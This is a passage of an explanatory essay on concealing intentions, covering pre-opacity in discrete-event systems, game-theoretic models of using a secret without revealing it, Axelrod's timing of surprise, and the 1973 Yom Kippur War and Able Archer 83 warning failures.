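### Hiding an attack until it happens

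For a surprise attack, it is enough that nobody can be sure of the goal until it is too late to respond. *Secure Your Intention* (Yang and Yin, 2020) calls a version of this property pre-opacity. It assumes an intruder who knows everything a system can do but sees only some of its moves. The system is K-step pre-opaque if the intruder can never be certain, K or more steps ahead, that the system will reach a secret state, such as a robot being at a target. If K is 2, for example, the intruder may become certain one step ahead but no earlier.

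In the first example, a robot may attack a certain location. The shortest route there takes three moves, all visible. The intruder can tell from the first move that an attack is coming, with two moves still to go.

A longer route takes five moves, and the intruder can't see the first. The next three look exactly like the moves on another route, which also starts with an unseen move but doesn't have to lead to the target. So the intruder can't be certain of an attack until the robot makes its fifth move and arrives. Hiding the attack requires two extra moves.

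Yang and Yin distinguished between hiding when something will happen and hiding that it will happen at all. Everyone may know that an army will attack this summer without knowing the day. The army could then have what they call "instant" pre-opacity, because the intruder can't name the exact step at which the secret event will occur. "Trajectory" pre-opacity is stronger because it also requires that the intruder can't tell that the event has become inevitable.

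They also considered secrets that are sequences of actions rather than single places. In their example, a person in a factory wants to go to the warehouse, workshop 2 and then workshop 3 without anyone predicting it. Two doors and two other areas have sensors. When the sensor on the door to workshop 2 goes off, the monitor can work out that the person came from the warehouse and will go to workshop 3 next, but it can never predict two steps ahead.

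Pre-opacity only keeps the intruder from being certain of what the robot intends, which is a low standard. Suppose 99 out of 100 robots whose moves look like those on the longer route go on to attack. The intruder has good reason to raise the alarm, but the attack still counts as hidden because one in a hundred is harmless. Yang and Yin suggested extending the theory to measure how much information leaks.

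An opponent may also know how a robot chooses its actions, not just which actions it can take. If the robot takes the longer route only when it intends to attack, and never uses the similar-looking harmless route, an intruder who has its software can rerun it and recognise the attack. To prevent this, the robot would have to use the harmless route regularly, which takes extra time and fuel on every trip. Similarly, an army that sets up field hospitals for every exercise, so that they don't reveal a real attack, uses extra time and supplies each time.

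A system is pre-opaque only if every route to a secret state is hidden. The robot's map fails this test for K = 2 because the shortest route gives two steps of warning. But a planner who can choose the route needs only one hidden route. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a related problem, hiding whether a system has already visited a secret state. In its four-location example, one path through the secret location produces signals that no harmless path could produce, so the whole system is insecure under the usual definition. The agent can still keep its secret by waiting one step at the start, because its signals then match those of a harmless path.

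### Who has to do the hard computing

Planning under partial observability can require an enormous amount of computing. Yang and Yin proved that checking whether a system is K-step pre-opaque is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Their method has to consider every set of locations where the intruder might believe the system to be. Twelve locations give up to 4,095 such sets, and each extra location roughly doubles the number.

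Determining whether a suitable plan exists in Kulkarni and colleagues' framework is harder still. They proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The planner has to keep track of the true situation and every situation the observer considers possible. Their smallest blocks problem described the world with 26 yes-or-no facts, which allow about 67 million situations and 2 to the power of about 67 million possible sets of situations.

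Cryptography usually protects a secret with a problem that is hard for the codebreaker to solve. When a planner hides a goal, the hard problems fall to the planner, or to the engineer checking that the system is secure. Their difficulty doesn't imply that the observer's task is hard, and the 1/k guarantee doesn't depend on that task being hard. A faster computer won't help an observer who can't tell two plans apart. But a planner may fail to find a good way to hide its goal even when one exists.

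These results describe the worst cases, and small problems can be much easier. Kulkarni and colleagues' program took about 30 seconds to a minute on average to find plans that fitted five goals. But these were toy problems, and to save time the program ran only the first stage of its search, which can miss a plan even when one exists.

### What better sensors take away

Kerckhoffs's principle can hold for plans. If plans for different goals produce the same signals, the opponent may have the planner's software, map and probabilities and still be unable to tell which goal the planner has. Secrecy then depends on the opponent not knowing the true goal or the result of the random draw, and on the limits of the opponent's sensors, which the planner usually cannot control.

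If the sensor in the blocks example also shows which block the robot is holding, the twelve-action plan that confused the first observer completely reveals the goal. The robot picks up C and D after putting A down, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top of it, so A can't be on C or D and must be on B.

Kulkarni and colleagues' program found a different twelve-action plan for the better sensor. The robot lays all the blocks on the table, puts B on C and then puts A on B. The observer sees B and A go onto other blocks but not which ones, so both A on B and B on C remain possible. (They present this as a plan for three goals, but the robot never touches D, so D on C is impossible and only two remain.)

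An opponent's sensor can also improve gradually. *Abstraction-Based Verification of Approximate Pre-Opacity for Control Systems* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts pre-opacity to physical measurements, which are never exact. In its example, a system follows one of two tracks. On the first track, the first two readings are 1.1 and 2.3, and the secret state comes next. On the second, the readings are 1.2 and 2.1, and the secret state comes one step later. An intruder whose instrument can't separate readings that differ by 0.2 or less can't tell when the secret state will come. An intruder with an exact instrument can tell by the second reading. The system behaves the same way whichever instrument the intruder has, so a planner who underestimates the opponent's instrument will get no sign of the mistake.

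Sometimes a planner wants an ally to have a better sensor than its opponent. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, a 2019 paper, describes a method that lets a planner require that the opponent be left with at least k possible goals and the ally with at most j. In the paper's example, a lorry has to deliver two particular packages out of four, with two at factory A and two at factory B. The opponent can't tell the packages apart, so six pairs are possible. The ally has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from. If the lorry takes one package from each factory, the ally is left with four possible pairs. If it takes both from factory A, the ally knows the exact pair, while the opponent still has six possibilities.

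The barcode database works like a key shared by a sender and recipient. If the opponent steals it, the plan that was clearest to the ally becomes just as clear to the opponent and narrows the six possible pairs to one, whereas the less helpful plan would have left four.

Chakraborti and colleagues noted that the research they surveyed assumed a passive observer, although a real one might move to higher ground for a better view. An army that loses a cipher key can issue a new one, but a planner whose opponent has found a better vantage point has to find other actions that look alike from there, which may not exist.

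## A player who gives away a secret by using it

A planner can protect a secret even from an opponent who sees every move by never acting on it, but then the planner gains nothing from it. Between 1965 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked out how much a player should use a secret when each use reveals some of it.

They worked under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was interested in gradual disarmament. Neither side could tell what an agreement would be worth to it, because neither knew what weapons the other had or could build. The reports were hard to find for decades and were not published until 1995, in Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In a review of the book, Sorin recalled hunting for copies of the reports in 1978.

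### A raider who wants one of two towns

The basic model has two possible games, each with its own table of payoffs. A random draw picks one of them, and only player 1 learns which. The players then play that game many times. In each round they choose their moves at the same time, then each sees the other's move but not the payoff. Whatever one player wins, the other loses.

Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, which shares the book's title, gives an example as two payoff tables without a story, [[1,0],[0,0]] and [[0,0],[0,1]]. They fit a story about a hidden intention, in which a raider wants something in either town A or town B, and the defender considers the two equally likely. Each night the raider attacks one town and the defender guards one. The raider wins 1 for attacking the wanted town when it is unguarded, and nothing otherwise.

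| | Raider wants A, defender guards B | Raider wants A, defender guards A | Raider wants B, defender guards B | Raider wants B, defender guards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A raider who attacks the town they want on the first night finds it unguarded half the time, so the expected win that night is 1/2. But the attack shows the defender which town to guard, and the raider wins nothing from the second night on.

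The raider can instead toss a coin each night to choose which town to attack, regardless of which one they want. They attack the wanted town half the time and find it unguarded on half of those nights, which earns an average of 1/4 a night for as long as the game lasts. After 100 nights the coin-tosser expects to have earned 25, compared with 1/2 for the direct raider, and the attacks have told the defender nothing about which town the raider wants.

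Let p be the probability the defender gives to town A. If the raider ignores the secret, the two sides in effect play the average of the two tables, weighted by p. Aumann and Maschler called the value of this average game u(p). It is the most the raider can guarantee per round without using the secret. Here u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at even odds and falls to zero as the defender becomes certain either way.

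### How much of the secret to use

A player can also give away part of a secret by letting it affect the odds of each move. Suppose the raider attacks A with probability 3/4 if they want A, and 1/4 if they want B. A defender who knows these odds and sees an attack on A will raise the probability that the raider wants A from 50% to 75%. An attack on B will lower it to 25%.

By Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma, the informed player can move the opponent's belief to any set of values that average out to the starting belief. If the opponent starts out believing with probability p that the first game is being played, the player can move that belief to q using a signal with overall probability λ. The player sends the signal with probability λq/p in the first game and λ(1 − q)/(1 − p) in the second.

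After the split, the player can stop using the secret and earn u at whichever belief resulted. On a graph of u, this lets the player reach any point on a straight line joining two points of the curve. The best the player can do is the concavification of u, written cav u. It is the lowest curve that is nowhere below u and has no dips, like a string stretched over the top of the graph.

Their theorem says that this is all the secret is worth in the long run. If vₙ(p) is the value per round of a game lasting n rounds, then

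cav u(p) ≤ vₙ(p) ≤ cav u(p) + C/√n

where C depends on the payoffs and the starting belief. With two possible games, Renault's version of the bound gives C = 2M√(p(1 − p)), where M is the largest payoff, ignoring signs. For the raider, C is 1. The graph of p(1 − p) is already a dome, so cav u equals u and leaking doesn't help in the long run. The raider can't average more than 0.35 a night over 100 nights, or 0.26 over 10,000.

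The error term comes from a limit on how far a belief can move. In Renault's proof, the defender knows the raider's strategy, updates their belief after every round, and plays the best reply to it. In any round, the raider can earn more than u at that belief only by letting the secret affect the odds of a move, and the defender's belief shifts by exactly the amount that those odds depend on the secret. Since a probability must stay between 0 and 1, the squares of these shifts add up to at most p(1 − p) on average. The average shift per round, and the extra profit with it, therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

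### When a partial leak is best

Another of Renault's examples has a different answer. The informed player chooses the row, and each entry is that player's winnings.

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: middle | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: middle | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

When the two games are equally likely, a player who ignores the secret earns an average of 0, because the opponent can always play right, where the payoffs of 2 and −2 cancel out. A player who reveals the secret also earns 0 from then on, because the opponent plays middle in game 1 and left in game 2.

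To beat an opponent who plays the right-hand column, the informed player has to match the row to the game, playing top in game 1 and bottom in game 2. But if the player matches too reliably, the opponent can infer the game from the row. Suppose the player picks one row at the start, matching with probability q, and repeats it forever. If the opponent always plays the right-hand column, the player's expected payoff is 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2. If the opponent instead assumes the row matches and plays the column that would then be safe, the player's expected payoff is 4(1 − q). Both payoffs equal 1 when q is 3/4.

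The player therefore earns 1 per round by leaking some of the secret, and nothing by leaking all or none of it. The opponent's belief moves to 75% or 25% after the first round and stays there, because the player repeats the same row every round and so reveals nothing more.

A player can sometimes reveal a secret by using it and lose nothing. *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion* (Tomala, 2021) gives an example with two possible games, where only the informed player knows which one is being played. The top row gives that player 1 in one game and the bottom row gives 1 in the other, whatever the opponent does. The informed player's first move reveals which game it is, but the player still gets 1 in every round. Ignoring the secret would give an average of only 1/2 if the two games were equally likely. Similarly, a raider loses nothing when the victim knows the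 target but has no guards to defend it.

### What this does to the argument

The argument that intentions can't stay hidden began with the premise that a plan has effects only through actions. Aumann and Maschler's model supports a stronger version. When the opponent sees every move, a player can't benefit from a secret without leaking some of it, and the theorem limits how much the player can gain from each leak. But the informed player chooses how much to leak and when to stop, and the raider never has to leak anything, so the observer may never learn the goal.

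The informed player doesn't need to hide the method either, so Kerckhoffs's principle still holds. A raider could announce the nightly coin toss in advance and still earn 1/4, just as Holmes could publish his odds of getting off at Canterbury. In the three-column game, the row-player could publish the 3/4 rule, as long as the game and the result of the random draw stayed secret.

The defender can do equally well without knowing the raider's method. Each morning the defender calculates the average loss so far in two ways, first assuming the raider wants A and then assuming the raider wants B. If only one average is above 1/4, the defender guards the corresponding town that night. If both are above 1/4, the defender guards each town with a probability proportional to how far its average exceeds 1/4. In a long game this keeps the average loss near or below 1/4 a night, whichever town the raider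 wants. A defender who tossed a coin each night would lose an average of 1/2 a night to a raider who always attacked the wanted town.

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extended part of the theorem to any payoff that depends only on how play goes in the long run. They showed that the informed player can guarantee as much as possible by revealing information only once, at the start. The convoy whose observer learned from earlier journeys is different, because that observer found out the true destination after every trip.

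### Britain's broken Enigma

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of the messages that German forces enciphered with the Enigma machine. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. It was valuable only if commanders acted on it, but each action gave the Germans a reason to ask how the British had known. If the Germans had concluded that Enigma was broken, they could have changed their machines or procedures and stopped the British from reading their messages.

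Suppose a German staff officer thinks there is a 5% chance that a cipher is broken, and that an unexplained attack on a convoy is four times as likely if it is. Three such attacks raise the officer's estimate to 77%. The British could keep the estimate down by supplying another explanation for the attacks. In the Mediterranean, where decrypted German and Italian messages revealed the movements of supply ships, they often sent an aircraft to fly within sight of a convoy before attacking it. The ships' crews would then report that the aircraft had found them. If an attack after such a flight were only 1.1 times as likely with a broken cipher as without one, three attacks would leave the estimate below 7%.

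A cover flight works by making the same event about equally likely under both explanations, which is Shannon's condition again. If aircraft appeared only over convoys, that pattern would suggest that someone knew where to look, so planners have to use some flights to search places where they expect to find nothing.

Before the German air raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940, Ultra decrypts warned of a large raid, but they referred to the target by a code word that British analysts had not connected with the city. In the best-known story about protecting Ultra, Churchill knew from the decrypts that Coventry was the target and let it burn rather than expose the source. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) notes that Anthony Cave Brown supported this story in *Bodyguard of Lies*, while the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed it.

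### When to spend a secret

Governments with a secret advantage do face the kind of choice described in the Coventry legend, although the legend itself is wrong. Axelrod, a political scientist, pointed out that using a cracked code, a double agent or a new weapon for a surprise risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

Axelrod illustrated the choice with a dice game in which the roll represents the stakes of the current event. His figures fit a game in which a player who uses the resource wins twice the number rolled, in dollars, and the game ends, while a player who waits pays the number rolled and rolls again. On average, using the resource on any roll earns $7, and waiting for a three or more earns $8.25, the best result. Holding out for a six loses an average of $3, because the cost of waiting exceeds the prize. Axelrod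 proved that the best policy in this type of model is always to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then use the resource.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into a rival's computers. They called the chance that the resource survives a year of use its stealth, S, and the chance that it survives a year without use its persistence, P. If w is the discount on next year's gains, T the threshold, s the current stakes, and G(T) the average gain when the owner uses the resource, its value is

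V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are again the roll of a die, w is 0.9, persistence (P) is 0.8 and stealth (S) is 0.4. Using the resource every year is worth 5.47, waiting for a three or more is worth 5.77, and waiting for a six is worth only 2.94. If persistence falls to 0.1 and stealth to 0.05, the owner should use the resource at once, because it will probably be useless next year. If stealth is as high as persistence, the owner should also use it every year, because using it doesn't increase the risk of losing it.

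The best threshold also depends on how the stakes are distributed. If the stakes on the six faces are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold in the first case rises from the third face to the fourth. Axelrod and Iliev argued that international politics is more like this second die, because its most important events matter far more than typical ones.

A rival's long silence is weak evidence that the rival is harmless, because the rival may be saving a secret resource for higher stakes. Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a secret way into the country's power grid, and that the rival would use it only on a six. After five quiet years, an observer who doesn't know the rolls should lower the estimate to 29%. If the observer knows that no six came up, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the rival would have stayed quiet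 with or without the resource. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warned against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate.

Axelrod similarly concluded that leaders who see a rival behave predictably through many minor events may become overconfident just as the stakes become large. He also thought better observation technology might increase the potential for surprise. This could happen if a government trusts a new sensor that its rival has learned to deceive.

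His model also applied to disarmament. A treaty can divide a withdrawal into stages of roughly equal importance, so that no single stage is worth using up a secret advantage to break the agreement.

There is little evidence that governments behave this way. Axelrod and Iliev cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. They argued that its persistence was low because it depended on four previously unknown software flaws, so the attackers had good reason to use it quickly. But they also reported that other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of browser flaws over three years. If that rate applied to Stuxnet's flaws and the flaws were independent, there was a more than 80% chance that none of the four would be rediscovered in three years.

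Axelrod and Iliev's clearest example of a mistake was China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in mines elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev accepted that the captain's release was important to China, but doubted that the stakes were any greater than in other situations that might soon arise. They concluded that China couldn't use its advantage the same way again, and so should have waited for much higher stakes. But in 2025, China restricted rare-earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production. China had kept much more of its advantage than they expected, which shows how hard it is to estimate the model's parameters even for a resource that everyone can see.

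### Where the theorem stops applying

Aumann and Maschler's main theorem assumes that the players' interests are strictly opposed, but in a crisis both sides may prefer a settlement to war. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) describes the dilemma of a strong state in such a crisis. The state wants its opponent to know its strength while they bargain, because this brings a better deal, but if war breaks out, it would rather have the opponent think it weak. In Slantchev's model, the state may pretend to be weak while bargaining, so an observer can't infer weakness from modest behaviour.

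Often both players have secrets, as in an example Renault gives. The first player can guarantee only that their average loss won't exceed 1/4 a round, while the second can guarantee only that the first won't come out ahead on average. Because these guarantees differ, the infinitely repeated game has no single value, so we can't use the theory to work out what the secrets are worth in it.

The opponent must also be able to see the moves. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) studies a variant of the raider's game in which the defender sees nothing useful unless they give up 2 units of payoff to look. A defender who stays for the whole game looks rarely enough that it barely lowers their average payoff, and still holds the raider to 1/4 a night. But if a new defender takes over each night and cares only about that night, nobody ever looks, so the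 raider can attack the wanted town every night and earn 1/2. When every defender can see the earlier moves without giving up any payoff, short-lived defenders do as well as a permanent one.

In the basic model, nature draws the secret only once, but people can change their intentions. If a fresh coin toss decided which town the raider wanted each night, the defender would learn nothing from one night's attack about the next. The raider could then act fully on the secret and earn 1/2 every night.

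The theorem also concerns averages over many rounds of equal importance. If there is only one round, the raider should attack the wanted town. In a longer game, the raider can toss a coin every night until the last and then use the secret. This earns (n + 1)/4 in total over n nights, which is 1/4 more than tossing a coin every night. The extra 1/4 makes almost no difference to the average of a long game, so it doesn't affect the theorem. But in a surprise attack, most of the stakes fall on one night. Suppose the last of 100 nights matters as much as 100 ordinary ones. A raider who waits until then to use the secret expects about 75 in total, compared with about 50 for one who tosses a coin to the end. The defender can't learn which town the raider wants from the first 99 attacks, because the raider chose those targets by coin toss.

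## Military exercises misread: Egypt in 1973 and NATO in 1983

Frequent exercises can hide an army's intentions, because an observer who has watched many of them learns little about whether the next one will turn into an attack. Egypt's army had practised near the Suez Canal for years before 6 October 1973, when it used an exercise as cover for an invasion. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet air units went on alert with armed aircraft.

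Both cases test premise 3, that preparations differ according to the goal. To an observer, an exercise works like a decoy goal, although it is usually the true goal.

### How much an indicator tells the observer

Intelligence analysts prepare for surprise attacks by listing warning indicators, the steps an enemy would be expected to take before attacking, such as issuing live ammunition or emptying hospital beds. Grabo explained the method in *Anticipating Surprise* after many years as a researcher for the US Watch Committee, which looked for signs of attack from 1950 to 1975. She distinguished an indicator from an indication, which is evidence that the enemy is taking one of these steps. A list helps analysts notice that small reports from different places may belong together.

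*Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack of 1941, explains why such evidence can still fail to give warning. She called clues to the enemy's real plan "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them "noise". Japanese agents reported on the ships in Pearl Harbor, but others sent similar reports from Manila and Panama. It was obvious only after the attack which reports had mattered.

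Exercises create a further difficulty because they can produce the same signals as an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army masses near a border 1,000 times, 20 times to attack and 980 times to exercise. It brings up bridging equipment before 90% of attacks and during 30% of exercises. An observer will then see the equipment before 18 attacks and during 294 exercises. Seeing it raises the chance of an attack from 2% to about 6%, so an attack is still improbable.

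Five such indicators would raise the chance to 83% if they were independent. But an exercise that includes bridges will probably also include artillery, ammunition and reservists. If the five always appear together, the observer learns no more from seeing all of them than from seeing one, and the chance stays at 6%.

A 6% chance of attack may still justify mobilising. If mobilising would avoid the whole loss from a surprise attack, it is worth doing whenever that loss would be more than about 17 times the cost of mobilising. In a study for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) described the purpose of warning as prompting a response that can prevent or reduce the threat. An analyst who reports only that an attack is improbable leaves out the size of the possible loss, which a government also needs to know when deciding whether to respond.

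### What Israel saw on the Suez Canal

Israel had held the east bank of the Suez Canal since the 1967 war. On 6 October 1973, it had fewer than 500 soldiers in the forts along the canal. Most of its army were reservists, and its defence plans assumed that military intelligence would give at least 48 hours' warning to call them up.

From late September, Israeli observers watched Egyptian units bring ammunition and bridging equipment up to the canal and prepare ramps down to the water. On 4 October Israeli aircraft photographed about 1,100 guns in the area, about 300 more than in late September. Egypt had also called up reservists. But it had announced an exercise, Tahrir 41, for the first week of October, and a realistic rehearsal of a canal crossing would need all of this.

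Each part of the build-up before the October 1973 war had its own harmless explanation. Egypt had called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year, and on 4 October it announced that it was releasing some of the latest group. Syria was massing troops on its border with Israel, but Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft in September, and analysts thought Syria might fear another clash or want limited revenge.

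In the spring of 1973 Israel had also received reports that Egypt would attack in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, ordered extra preparations and a partial mobilisation, which together reportedly cost about $35 million. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought an attack unlikely, and none came. His judgment therefore carried more weight by October, and another mobilisation would have been harder to justify.

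Zeira's analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, or missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". It was based partly on Egyptian documents and had once been an accurate account of Egyptian thinking. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He planned to seize a strip of land that anti-aircraft missiles on the west bank of the Suez Canal could protect.

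Under the Concept, analysts inferred Egypt's intentions from its weapons. This can work as long as a leader refuses to act without those weapons, but a leader can quickly change his plan. Sadat changed his without having to change anything along the canal, and the analysts were watching for weapons he no longer needed.

In the invented example, the Concept amounts to a much lower starting probability, such as one in 1,000 instead of one in 50. Five independent indicators would then raise the chance of an attack to only about 20%, and five that always appear together would raise it to 0.3%. An analyst could therefore read every report about bridges and guns correctly and still expect no war.

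On 1 and 3 October 1973, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be camouflage for an attack. His superior did not pass the reports on.

A sign that rarely accompanies exercises would have been more useful than another one that usually does. During the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Suppose this happens before 50% of attacks but during only 1% of exercises, and is independent of the bridging equipment. It would then raise the chance of an attack from 6% to 75%. An analyst who began at one in 1,000 would reach only 13% after both signs.

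Israeli analysts had no good explanation for the evacuation. Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert on 5 October, but military intelligence still considered an Egyptian attack improbable and the government did not call up the reserves. American intelligence also failed to predict the war. A later official review, quoted in Batchelder's *Combating Surprise*, called the American analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

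### Many hands and few who know

An invasion needs tens of thousands of participants, and any of them might talk. Egypt reduced this risk by telling most of them at the last moment. In *The War of Atonement* (1975), Chaim Herzog, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, reported that of about 8,000 Egyptian prisoners, only one said he had known on 3 October that war was coming, and 95% said they had learned it on the morning of the attack. Among 18 captured colonels and lieutenant colonels, four had known on 4 October, one found out the next day, and 13 found out on the morning of the attack.

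A soldier who thinks he is on an exercise can tell a spy only that. He also behaves accordingly, so he doesn't give the plan away by writing a farewell letter home. Egyptian commanders made the activity look more routine by having some soldiers fish and swim along the Suez Canal.

This arrangement resembles a cipher, in which the method is separate from the key. Israel could see the men and equipment moving. The secret that changed the meaning of these movements was very short: this exercise was cover for a real attack, which would begin on a certain date. Only a few people had to know this in advance, and Sadat could have postponed the attack without changing most of the preparations.

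Telling participants about a plan late usually leaves them less prepared, because they can't rehearse it beforehand. Egypt avoided much of this problem by having units practise their own parts of the crossing for years on other stretches of water. Engineers, for example, could learn to assemble a bridge without knowing when or whether an army would cross it.

But a short secret is also easy to betray. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, was an informant for Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad. Late on 5 October he met the head of Mossad in London and told him the war would begin the next day. His message reached Israeli leaders before dawn. They expected the attack at about six in the evening, but Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon.

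Israel therefore had about ten hours' warning instead of 48. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilisation that morning but rejected Elazar's proposal to strike first. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent working for Egypt, but Mossad's former head denied it. Marwan's warning was still more useful than any photograph of the canal, because he could report what Egypt's leaders had decided.

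### What the Agranat Commission found

The Israeli government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission found that military intelligence had received plenty of warning evidence but misjudged it by holding on to the Concept. The commission also criticised Zeira for assuring the army that he could give enough warning for the reserves to mobilise.

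The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. It did not hold Meir or her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, directly responsible, though Meir resigned soon afterwards. It also wanted other government bodies to produce their own assessments so that decisions would depend less on one military office.

The commission knew how the exercise had ended, which made the evidence look clearer than it had been at the time. Counting guns and bridges could not have shown whether Egypt was going to attack, because a large exercise would have used them too. Israel's more serious mistake was failing to check whether Egypt still believed what the Concept assumed it did. Israel had also built a defence that required certainty two days before an attack, when its best evidence could support only a probability.

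### A list of signs for nuclear war

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began its own system of warning indicators for a surprise nuclear attack by the West. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov led the KGB, the Soviet security service, before he became the country's leader in November 1982. In a secret speech, he told KGB officers that they must not miss signs of a coming war. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published the text of the speech.

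In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 study of Soviet-bloc archives, Miles described the signs that RYAN's designers wanted agents to look for. Some were military, such as extra maintenance on nuclear missiles. Others were less directly military, including unusually full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, large blood drives, the removal of museum treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. The designers did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986.

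Such a list describes what an attack might look like, but a sign's value depends just as much on how often it appears when no attack is coming. If each of the 292 signs were present on 5% of ordinary days, agents could find about 15 on an average day, so a report listing 15 signs would not be evidence of a coming nuclear war.

In October 1983, Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London, both of which could precede a nuclear attack. The bases had tightened security after the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, and the two governments were discussing the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

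The reporting rules made matters worse. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, KGB posts had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. If officers report every warning sign they see but not the many that are absent, their headquarters will overestimate the danger.

RYAN was also meant to use computers. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes an American account of a Soviet model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. But weights can't correct for missing information about ordinary days. Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, thought the proposed signs were still too narrow, and his foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, considered the project a waste of time.

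### What was different about Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In November 1983 it came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises with real troops. In the scenario, NATO responded to a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe by using nuclear weapons, first in a limited way and then on a large scale.

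Several details had changed since earlier years. The State Department's documentary history *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV* quotes a British summary saying NATO used new message formats for the move from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with NATO forces already at general alert, but this time messages simulated their move from normal readiness through each stage of alert, as might happen before a real war.

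Jones and colleagues reported that some aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. During Autumn Forge, 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. In an American after-action report obtained by the National Security Archive, officers worried because participants had accidentally called B-52 bomber flights "strikes".

The Soviet Union had reason to consider that an exercise might be cover for an attack. It had used exercises as cover before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, as Russia would again before invading Ukraine in 2022. Soviet war plans also included using exercises this way. NATO commanders knew they didn't intend to attack, but Soviet analysts could not assume this.

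Suppose the analyst starts by giving an attack a 20% chance, instead of the 2% in the first example. An indicator as strong as the bridging equipment raises this to 43%, and a second, independent one raises it to 69%, though the evidence is no stronger than before. An observer may therefore dismiss a real attack, as Israel did, if the starting probability is too low, or see an attack in a harmless exercise if it is too high.

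### The Soviet alert

In response to the exercise, the Soviet air force in East Germany placed its fighter-bomber divisions on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were to be armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. The State Department volume also describes helicopters moving nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, more than 36 intelligence flights, and a halt to other flying from 4 to 10 November. On 8 or 9 November the KGB sent its posts in Western Europe a telegram about an increased alert at American bases.

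Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, learned about the alert in East Germany on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots advised waiting because he thought there was too little evidence to justify a real alert.

A month later he saw a second intelligence report, which stated that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In January 1989, shortly before retiring, he wrote a memorandum about how dangerous the episode might have been. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the State Department published the memorandum in 2021 and then quietly removed it from its official history.

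American warning analysts had trouble interpreting the halt in Soviet flying for much the same reason that Israel had trouble interpreting Tahrir 41. The alert began on a Wednesday evening. Two days without flights led into a weekend, and the following Monday was the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, a major Soviet holiday, so each quiet day had an ordinary explanation. The analysts raised a warning only on about 9 November, after photographs showed armed fighters on alert. By then the halt had lasted nearly a week.

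### The dispute over the war scare

Perroots's memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. The board reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. Its 1990 report, declassified in 2015, concluded that American actions might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

The board had little doubt that the exercise had worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how much. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing either to strike before NATO did or to retaliate. It acknowledged that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but doubted that intelligence would have detected every preparation.

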